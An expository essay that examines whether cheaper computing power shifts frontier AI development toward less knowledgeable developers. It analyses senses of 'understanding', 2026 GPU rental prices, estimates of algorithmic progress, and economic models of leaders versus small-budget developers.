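# Does cheap compute shift frontier AI toward developers who understand their systems less?

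## The claim and the terms it depends on

Computing power has become much cheaper over the past few decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have bought far more of it. Several writers on the risks of AI argue that cheap computing power lets people build capable systems with less theoretical grasp of what they are building, so development moves toward people who understand their systems less and make them less safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a causal claim with several steps, and some of its terms, especially "understand", have more than one meaning.

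### How people build AI systems

Most AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares the network's output with the right answer, which here is the word that actually came next. It then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The result is a trained model, which is the same function with its numbers fixed. People write the training procedure and choose the data, but they don't write the rules by which the finished model works, and they can learn almost nothing about those rules by reading its numbers one by one.

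Compute means the arithmetic operations used to train or run such a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with speed, which is the number of operations per second. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind soon afterwards, reported in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10^13 operations a second. In a week, it would perform about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Legg expected that by 2020 there would be a supercomputer capable of 10^18 operations a second, which would reach the same total in six seconds.

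The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date and the developers who build them. It moves as systems improve, so a developer can match last year's leaders and still be far from the frontier.

### Bostrom's argument and its forerunners

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* asks whether progress in computer hardware is good for the world. Katja Grace summarizes the chapter's answer in *Superintelligence 27*, part of her guide for an online reading group on the book. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad. With more hardware at a given date, builders are likely to need less understanding and are more likely to use brute force, meaning methods that work through a huge number of possibilities or examples instead of reasoning out which ones matter. Both changes probably increase the danger. More hardware also gives small projects a better chance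 against larger ones, and small projects are less likely to care about safety.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom used "computing overhang" to describe a world in which computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence stays out of reach. When somebody finds the software, the hardware to run it is already plentiful and cheap. Grace's summary links such an overhang to a faster jump in machine intelligence, with less time for anyone to respond. An overhang would also help a small project, which could then afford hardware that was previously too expensive.

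Bostrom concluded that, on balance, more hardware seems bad from an impersonal point of view, one that does not count only the people now alive. Grace also recorded that Kenzi Amodei thought he was probably right but disputed two of his supporting points: his low estimate of the risk in waiting, and his suggestion that the world already has enough hardware for better communication and deliberation. Neither objection concerns the step from cheap hardware to poor understanding. Grace thought that step was worth measuring, and listed the extent of substitution between hardware and software as a question for research. She pictured the substitution with indifference curves, lines that join the mixes of hardware and software that give equal performance.

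Parts of the argument are older than the book. In the 2009 post, Legg no longer thought raw computing power was the main obstacle to human-level AI, since the harder question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". But more power would still help, because researchers could try more algorithms and accept less efficient ones. They could rely more on trial and error and less on insight, and the insight they still needed could be cruder. Legg drew no conclusion about safety from this.

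In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised readers to think about the minimum understanding researchers need to build AI, rather than how much hardware it requires. That minimum falls as hardware improves. His extreme example is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding. More computing power makes AI easier to build, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why it should make it easier to give AI goals that are good for people. So cheaper hardware brings closer the one outcome he called unacceptable, in which people succeed in building AI but fail to give it such goals.

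Yudkowsky thought AI would become easier to build but still not easy. He expected the first success to come from someone making a tremendous effort at the earliest moment when such an effort was enough, not from a hobbyist. This is in some tension with Bostrom's point about small projects.

### Three senses of "understanding"

In December 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". According to the short summary at the top of *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, he held that anyone who wants real progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. A reader in that discussion disagreed, replying that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work, and beat the alternatives, without people understanding them. The reader is right on the facts, but the two positions are partly about different things,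 since the summary concerns knowing what intelligence is and the reply concerns knowing how a finished product works. Neither mentions a third kind of knowledge, which every successful developer has.

Domain theory is knowledge of what a system models, such as chess strategy for a chess program, the physics of proteins for a program that predicts their shapes, or the dynamics of the atmosphere for a weather model. For a system meant to be generally intelligent, the domain theory would be a theory of intelligence, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

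Engineering knowledge is knowing how to train a system so that it works, whether or not one can explain why it works. Much of it consists of small insights. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts from 2008, the economist Robin Hanson discussed Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas long before others did, but his team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If training an AI system also depends on many such insights, a newcomer can't acquire them just by buying chips.

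Knowledge of the trained model means being able to explain how a finished model produces its outputs and to predict where it will fail. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to gain this knowledge.

A neuroscience contest shows that developers can have strong engineering knowledge while knowing little about the domain or the model they trained. AE Studio's *The Difference Between Scientific Progress and Better Software* reports that the company's team won the first round of the NLB challenge, a benchmark for models of brain activity, without specialist knowledge of the brain. The team's engineering knowledge was good enough to beat the field, but it also knew little about its trained model, since the article describes such a model as a black box, though probably more accurate than one a scientist could learn from. Whether the team understood what it built therefore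 depends on which kind of knowledge is meant. According to the article, the only way to improve a model without domain knowledge is to use more computing power, and progress will be incremental unless neuroscientists learn more about the brain. The contest's recordings and scoring rules presumably had a good deal of neuroscience built into them before any outsider entered.

### Two readings of "shift"

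There are two ways frontier development could shift toward people who understand their systems less. Other developers, such as a small firm, a university group or a government with little experience, could build what only the leaders could build before. Or the same developers could come to understand their systems less, because they find that a larger training run gets them further than another year of theory. Bostrom's remark about small projects concerns the first possibility. Yudkowsky's falling minimum applies equally to a large, well-funded laboratory that keeps its lead.

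Evidence for one reading is often not evidence for the other. An industry could narrow to a few very rich companies, rather than open up to newcomers, while every one of those companies trained models it could not explain. Newcomers could also enter in large numbers and know as much as the leaders, because they had read the same papers and hired from the same places.

"Less" is also ambiguous. A developer may know more about its models each year and still fall behind, if the models grow more capable and complicated faster than its knowledge grows. Whether that counts as understanding less depends on which danger is being considered. For predicting failures, the gap between what a system can do and what its developer knows about it matters more than how much the developer knows in total.

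### The four links

Taken apart, the claim is a chain:

1. The relevant cost falls.
2. The fall helps newcomers more than leaders.
3. Compute replaces knowledge.
4. Less knowledge brings worse safety practice or worse failures.

The claim depends on a chain of four links, and each can fail while the others hold, so the whole chain can be much less likely than any single link. As an invented example, if each link has an 80 percent chance of holding and the links are independent, the chain has about a 41 percent chance. If the developers stay the same but understand less, the link about newcomers isn't needed, and the figure rises to about 51 percent.

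The claim assumes that cheaper compute makes frontier AI cheaper to develop. The price of one arithmetic operation can mislead, because a would-be developer has to pay for a whole project, including chips or rented time on them, electricity, data, and the salaries of people who can make training work. If operations got cheaper while the total cost of reaching a given capability held steady or rose, that would count against the assumption. Even if that total fell, the assumption could still fail at the frontier, because each generation of leading systems might cost more than the one before.

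When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect). But leaders pay the lower price too. Yudkowsky doubted that controls on supercomputers would prevent AI, because yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop. That is right, but leaders will have more powerful supercomputers by then. If they spend the savings on larger systems and keep their lead, the access effect won't bring newcomers to the frontier, though it may still let them cause whatever harm last year's capabilities allow.

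Newcomers may also catch up for reasons unrelated to cheap compute. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Unequal resources widen the gap, and so does any advantage that past wins give in the next round. Leaked information narrows it, because rivals copy the best competitor. If a follower catches up by copying, that is poor evidence that cheaper chips were the cause.

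Some prominent people have doubted that compute can replace knowledge. Hertling (2016) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, rejecting the idea that AI would surpass human intelligence simply because computing got cheaper: "We fundamentally do not understand how general learning works." Hertling thought Zuckerberg misjudged the importance of Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips providing more computing power at a given price. The following decade's results count against Zuckerberg's reasoning, because developers built language models that write essays and working programs without a settled theory of why such training succeeds. But they also needed new methods and vast collections of text, so these results do not show that compute alone is enough.

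The term "brute force" has the same complication. Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* distinguishes the brute force of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which considered a huge number of positions, from that of speech recognition, which needs a lot of data. The speech recognition it describes worked well for white men speaking their native language in a quiet room, and worse for women, children, non-native speakers and in noise. Faster chips alone would not have supplied the missing recordings. Evidence against this link would be a run of cases in which the developer with more theory and less compute won, or in which large efforts stalled until somebody supplied an idea. The result could also be mixed, because compute may replace domain theory while raising the demand for engineering knowledge. "Less understanding" would then be true of the domain but not of the engineering.

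Safety practice covers what developers do to find and limit harm, which includes testing, safeguards, disclosure, and delaying or withholding release. Yudkowsky uses an analogy with bridges to argue that safety depends on understanding. Civil engineers cannot tell whether any arbitrary structure will carry 30 tons, but they can design a particular bridge that they know will, with a margin to spare. Builders who assemble parts that happen to work have no such assurance. Yet he also says that ignorance is not deadly in itself, provided the builders know they are ignorant, and that the danger comes from mistakenly believing the system is safe.

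He illustrated it with a story that he warned may be apocryphal. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted 100 further photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The researchers didn't know what the trained model had learned, and the photographs they tested it on had the same flaw as the training data. The Pentagon's tests exposed the fault because they used different pictures, although the testers knew no more about the network's internal workings than the researchers did.

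The link between ignorance and less safe AI would fail if developers with little understanding tested their systems as thoroughly, and held them back as readily, as those with more, and if their systems then did no more harm. Carelessness is separate from ignorance, because a developer can know a great deal and care little about safety. Bostrom's small projects are dangerous partly because they may care less about safety. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky complained that people kept asking him about terrorists building AI, when he wanted them to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default. A reckless release by an expert team doesn't support the claim that ignorance makes AI less safe, and if such releases caused most of the harm, they would count against it.

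## What has become cheaper and what has not

"Cheap compute" can refer to at least four prices: an operation on a newly bought chip, an hour on a rented one, a fixed level of capability, and a training run at the frontier. These have moved in different directions. The computation a dollar buys on a new chip has risen for decades, and a given capability gets cheaper each year, probably by a lot. But renting chips became more expensive in 2026, and the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Whether compute has become cheaper for a would-be developer, as the claim assumes, depends on which of these prices they have to pay.

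### Chips and rents

Developers train most AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple operations at once. Nvidia dominates the market. Its main data-center chips are the A100 (announced in 2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200 (2024). The H200 is an H100 with more memory.

One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times as many as the desktop computer in Legg's 2009 post, though at lower numerical precision. It would finish that computer's week of work in under two hours, and renting an H100 for two hours cost about $5 in October 2026. Training runs don't keep chips at top speed, so the actual cost would be perhaps two or three times higher.

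Price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys. Robi Rahman estimated in 2024 that hardware of a given performance gets about 30 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation after one year and roughly 35 times as much after ten.

Renters don't receive all of this improvement, because owners charge more for faster chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that publishes compute price indexes, compares the cost of generating a million output tokens (words or parts of words) with two open-weight models on rented chips at full use. With the older model, Llama-2-70B, the cost was $0.28 on an A100, $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on a B200. The H100 is much faster than the A100, but its rent was higher by almost the same proportion. With gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its parameters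 for each token, the six-year-old A100 was the cheapest, at $0.12. Some of these figures are estimates, and the A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different setups, so small differences mean little.

GPU rents then rose during the year while token prices fell, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The size of the increase depends on the chip and on who measures it. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) compares two indexes for the B200 in early December, and 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports a third, from the data firm Silicon Data. The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices in October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

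| Chip | Price per hour | Period in 2026 | Change | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Ornn's spot index | March to September | +20% | Ornn |
| H100 | Nebius's list price | from October 1 | $3.85 to $4.50 (+17%) | 钛媒体 |
| H200 | Nebius's list price | from October 1 | $4.50 to $5.40 (+20%) | 钛媒体 |
| B200 | Silicon Data's spot price | May to November | +28% | 钛媒体 |
| B200 | Ornn's price | September to December | $6.38 to $8.92 (+40%) | Сизов |
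| B200 | SemiAnalysis's price | September to December | $5.52 to $6.62 (+20%) | Сизов |

Over the same three months, one of the two B200 indexes rose twice as much as the other. Most of the data comes from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, whereas the largest cloud companies do more of their business through long contracts. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. However, the two figures came from different samples and days.

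The evidence shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes GPU clusters as hard to rent. Demand was high even for older chips. Ornn found that customers were renting 90 percent of listed A100 capacity in September, up from 74 percent in March, even though providers had increased the listed capacity by 13 percent.

There are some signs that the shortage may ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November, but Сизов quoted index publishers who had seen only a small, one-time dip after new restrictions on data centers that serve Chinese users. Between May and November, the B200's spot price rose 28 percent, while the price of a two-year contract rose only 14 percent. Ornn's analysts put the hourly price of a five-year B200 contract at about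 54 percent of the one-month price, which suggests that they expect rents to fall a long way, though these prices are analysts' estimates and not binding offers.

So compute did not get cheaper in 2026, at least for developers who rent it, and the first link in the argument failed in its most literal form. This may be temporary, because a 40 percent rise in rental prices cancels about one year of improvement in chips, and chips have been improving for decades.

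Ornn calculated that a B200 rented out at December prices earns back its purchase price in about nine months, Сизов reported. A company that can afford to buy chips and keep them busy for several years therefore pays much less per operation than one that rents by the hour, even after paying for electricity and buildings. The rise in rents fell mainly on developers who rent, the same group that is supposed to benefit from cheap compute according to the claim.

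### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability, because methods or data improve. This is called algorithmic progress. If a test score takes 10^25 FLOP to reach in one year and 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the next, progress was fivefold.

Researchers agree that progress has been fast, but their estimates of the rate vary widely. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, collected estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Including error bars, they range from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of about 300 per year.

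Researchers make these estimates from released models. For each model, they need the release date, a capability score, and the training compute. They then use one of two methods.

One way to estimate the rate of progress is to fit a line. The researcher picks a capability level and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, these models should lie near a downward-sloping line, and the slope gives the rate of progress. If the line drops by *b* powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^*b* each year.

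*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" here means reaching a capability level that somebody else has already reached. The researcher fitted one line for each capability level and then combined the slopes. An average weighted by personal judgment implied that the required compute fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months, while the median slope implied a 16-fold fall. The data were the same, so the choice of average alone changed the estimate almost fourfold. The researcher expected about a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

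Each line is also fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can greatly change its slope. The Epoch AI review mentions a fitted rate of 30,000-fold a year but dismisses it as an outlier.

The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. A simple version assumes that capability depends on

log(training compute) + *g* × time,

where *g* is the rate of algorithmic progress. This uses more of the data, but the answer is only as good as the assumed relationship. In this version, every developer has equally good methods on any given date, which is plainly false. The author of the Epoch AI review had made this assumption in an earlier paper of his own, and reports an objection from Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The author called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal."

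Both methods have several problems. Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers can't follow one test for long. Neither method captures much of the progress in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Leaving this out probably makes the estimates too low. But developers can also tune a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work, which makes the estimates too high.

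Single comparisons offer a rough check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as its GPT-3 of 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Using the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3. With post-training included, the review gives a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but calls this a guess that might change from day to day. A range that wide is hard to use for planning, but even at its lower end, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every year.

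### How much is better data

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Epoch AI's reviewer found this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different.

The reviewer suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress, and credits Beren Millidge with the case for this explanation. GPT-2's developers trained it on web text with little processing. Later developers filtered and rewrote their text, chose the mixture with care, and added synthetic data (examples generated by another model), often aimed at the tasks they wanted the new model to do well. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so data's share is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a few methods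 save more compute the larger the training run, and these may explain part of the rest.

If data is the main reason compute needs have fallen, a tenfold fall in compute does not mean a tenfold fall in cost, because developers spend some of what they save on chips on getting data collected, written or checked. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue according to the review, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data.

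Better methods and better data are both forms of engineering knowledge. When a capability gets cheaper even though compute rents are rising, chip prices can't be the cause. Somebody has found a way to produce it with fewer operations. If the method or the data is public, a newcomer can still benefit without having made the discovery or being able to explain why it works. The newcomer's savings then come from other people's knowledge as much as from cheap compute.

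### The price of running a model

Running a finished model has its own price, which matters to people who use a model or build products on it without training one. For Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of a test was the number of tokens a model used multiplied by the price per token. They gathered prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and fitted the equation

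log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time,

with the test scores put on a stretched scale, since they can't go below zero or above 100 percent. β₂ then measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. Among the models that offered the best results for the money, the price fell 5 to 10 times a year.

Part of that fall came from competition rather than efficiency. Phillips attributes the drop in token prices in 2026 partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. They then divided by Rahman's estimate of the fall in hardware prices, which left algorithmic progress of a factor of about 3 a year. Open-weight models may not have improved at quite the same rate as the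 best closed models, but they were only a few months behind.

The average combines very different rates for easy and hard tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price for the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. For a software engineering test, there was too little data to rule out zero progress.

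龙 reported a higher estimate in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says the cost of running models of equal quality falls about 60-fold a year. His figure includes better hardware as well as better models, so the fair comparison is with the 5-to-10-fold estimate, not the 3-fold one, but the gap is still large. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower than other published ones partly because they priced whole tests instead of single tokens. Newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer, so a lower price per token does not always make an answer cheaper.

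They also found that the total cost of testing the models in their dataset had stayed level or risen. Any given level of performance became cheaper, but newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length, and running one software test on some of them cost thousands of dollars. A university group now needs less money to test last year's best model than it did a year ago, but it may need more to test this year's.

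### Frontier runs and a worked example

Training costs have split in the same way, and by more: each operation has become cheaper, but the leading developers' total spending has risen steeply. Their budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and chips deliver about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, so a frontier developer can buy about five times as much compute each year. The growth rate is an average since 2020 and may not continue. Epoch AI's reviewer noted that capabilities had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

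Suppose a developer spends $100 million on rented compute to train a model at the frontier. A year later, another developer wants to train an equally capable model. Rents have risen by 35 percent, a figure chosen to lie between the two autumn increases for the B200. If algorithmic progress was threefold, the second developer needs a third of the operations and pays 1.35 times as much for each:

$100 million × 1.35 ÷ 3 = $45 million.

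With tenfold progress, the cost is $13.5 million. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier training run has grown from $100 million to $350 million.

| Algorithmic progress in one year | Cost if rents stay level | Cost if rents rise 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | $91 million | $123 million |
| 2 times | $50 million | $68 million |
| 3 times | $33 million | $45 million |
| 10 times | $10 million | $13.5 million |
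| 50 times | $2 million | $2.7 million |

Higher rents add about a third to the bill, so matching last year's frontier becomes more expensive only if algorithmic progress is slower than 1.35 times a year, and few estimates are that low. The rate of progress matters much more than rents, but nobody knows it well. The difference between threefold and tenfold progress changes the bill by more than a factor of three. At either rate, matching last year's frontier has become much cheaper, while reaching the current frontier has become much more expensive. The new frontier run costs about 8 times as much as a run that matches last year's frontier if progress was threefold, and 26 times as much if it was tenfold.

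The example treats the whole $100 million as compute. Suppose instead that $40 million of it went on salaries and data, and that these cost the same a year later. The second developer would then pay $60 million with threefold progress and $46 million with tenfold progress. However fast the methods improved, the total would stay above $40 million unless the developer also found cheaper data or hired fewer engineers.

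## Who gains when a capability gets cheaper

Two papers published in 2025 model how leaders and newcomers compete as training gets more efficient. One concludes that the biggest spenders will usually stay ahead, while the other concludes that developers on small budgets will nearly catch up. Both assume that better methods, a form of engineering knowledge, reach every developer at the same time. Neither includes domain theory or knowledge of the trained model, so the papers address who can build a system but not how well the builder understands it.

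### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break training into two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars and gets *b* operations in return:

b = h(i).

Training then turns the operations into performance *p*, such as the accuracy of an image classifier:

p = a(b).

Here *h* stands for the price-performance of hardware and *a* for the efficiency of the training methods. Together they give performance as a function of money:

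p = a(h(i)).

Both conversions improve with time. Next year the same dollars will buy more operations, and the same operations will produce a better model.

A given level of performance therefore costs less (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The access effect can be large. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

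Suppose an efficiency improvement gives every developer ten times as much useful compute per dollar. A leader with 100 times a follower's budget had 100 times as much useful compute before the improvement, and still does afterward. As long as more compute produces a better model, the leader will have the better model.

In a hypothetical example, a new capability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold each year. Three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. The richest gets the capability after one year, the next after two and the poorest after three. By then the richest can train a model with 100 times the compute that the capability requires.

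A ceiling on performance changes this. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left a richer developer little to improve. The performance effect then gives the leader almost nothing, while the access effect keeps bringing others up to the same level. A ceiling can also be practical. A larger vocabulary doesn't improve a voice control that only has to recognize a fixed set of commands.

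Even near a performance ceiling, a small advantage can be worth a lot when developers compete head to head. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where the trader with the slightly faster program gets the profit. A leader may also have locked in its customers by the time its rivals catch up.

### Growing budgets, private methods and released models

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, everyone shares the improvements, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax each assumption.

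Leading developers have increased their budgets much faster than anyone else. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Such growth widens the leaders' existing lead in compute.

Leading developers also keep their methods private. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than an outsider would. Pilz and colleagues add that large training runs are hard to engineer, so compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model.

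Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private methods matter. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used a regression to divide performance among training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and private advantages contributed about equally.

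This supports both halves of the Pilz model, since leaders lead mainly by spending and old capabilities get much cheaper, but it counts against the assumption that everyone shares the improvements. The regression estimates show every major developer using compute more efficiently than the small ones, from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft, though the DeepSeek estimate is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. So a typical newcomer has less money and gets less out of each operation. It is harder to tell whether newcomers lack engineering knowledge, because an advantage from better data or a stronger model to learn from would look the same in the regression. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it relied on outside estimates for the compute of some closed models.

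Some improvements may help large developers more than small ones, even when everyone can read about them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods. The improvements they tested or found in the literature together raised efficiency less than 100-fold at small scale, while an earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

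They attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more compute in larger runs: the move from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger.

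If they are right, the access effect is weakest for the developers with the least money. But this may not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might find better methods for small ones.

When a leader releases a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, followers no longer have to pay for the training run. Anyone can have the capability without the money or engineering knowledge that produced it. Stealing the parameters would have the same effect. A company that sells access over the internet also spreads the capability, but it can still monitor use and cut people off.

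### When more compute buys less

Pilz and colleagues briefly mention that steeply diminishing returns would act much like a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) centres its argument on this point. Its "meek" models come from developers with small, fixed budgets.

They measure performance by loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a model trained with *C* operations in the most efficient way, they take the loss to be

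L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Loss cannot fall below 1.7 however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the loss above that floor takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit equally. The meek developer goes on spending $1,000 per model, while the leader spends 3.57 times as much each year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After *t* years the gap in loss is

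gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)].

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too. It is largest at

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.9) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57),

or about 3.3 years. The table works the equation through. Its last column is the time since the leader's model had the loss that the meek model has now.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag |
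| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | about $110 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The budget in the last row is about the size of the world economy, so it isn't a realistic forecast. But the convergence doesn't depend on it, because the gap still closed when Gundlach and colleagues stopped the leader's budget from growing after five years. The date of the peak is less certain. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

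The last column shows that the meek developer falls further behind in time every year. After two decades, it is training models that the leader could have trained almost ten years earlier. It catches up only in loss, which ten years of the leader's progress no longer reduce by much.

In their data on real models, the best commercial models with a low price per token were catching up with the best models overall. But the gap between the best models of a fixed size and the best overall seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

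### Whether the remaining gap matters

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, followers eventually reach each capability, and the leader is never behind. They differ on how much the leader's remaining advantage is worth, which depends on what one measures.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT research group, shows when the gap closes. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log(*C*)). That is extremely slow, since log(log(*C*)) rises by the same small amount each time *C* is squared.

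Two measures of the same skill can fall on opposite sides of this line. One is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The other is its success rate on tasks that take a person four hours. Fogelson and colleagues modelled a leader and a meek developer who both start from GPT-4 in March 2023. They assumed that the leader's task length doubles every seven months and that the meek developer follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

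| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, leader | Task length, meek | Four-hour tasks, leader | Four-hour tasks, meek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99% | 92% |

After ten years, the meek developer has nearly caught up on four-hour tasks, but the gap in task length has grown from a factor of 14 to about 200. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that neither paper is completely right. A company that wants routine four-hour jobs done would barely notice the difference between the two models, while that difference would be the main concern for a company that wants a year-long project done.

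Small developers will eventually reach dangerous capabilities where the harm depends on crossing a threshold, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. But when the harm depends on beating an active defender, a leading developer who works for the defence may keep an advantage.

Recent evidence also casts doubt on loss as a measure of what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss to compare progress across developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed that loss predicts how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

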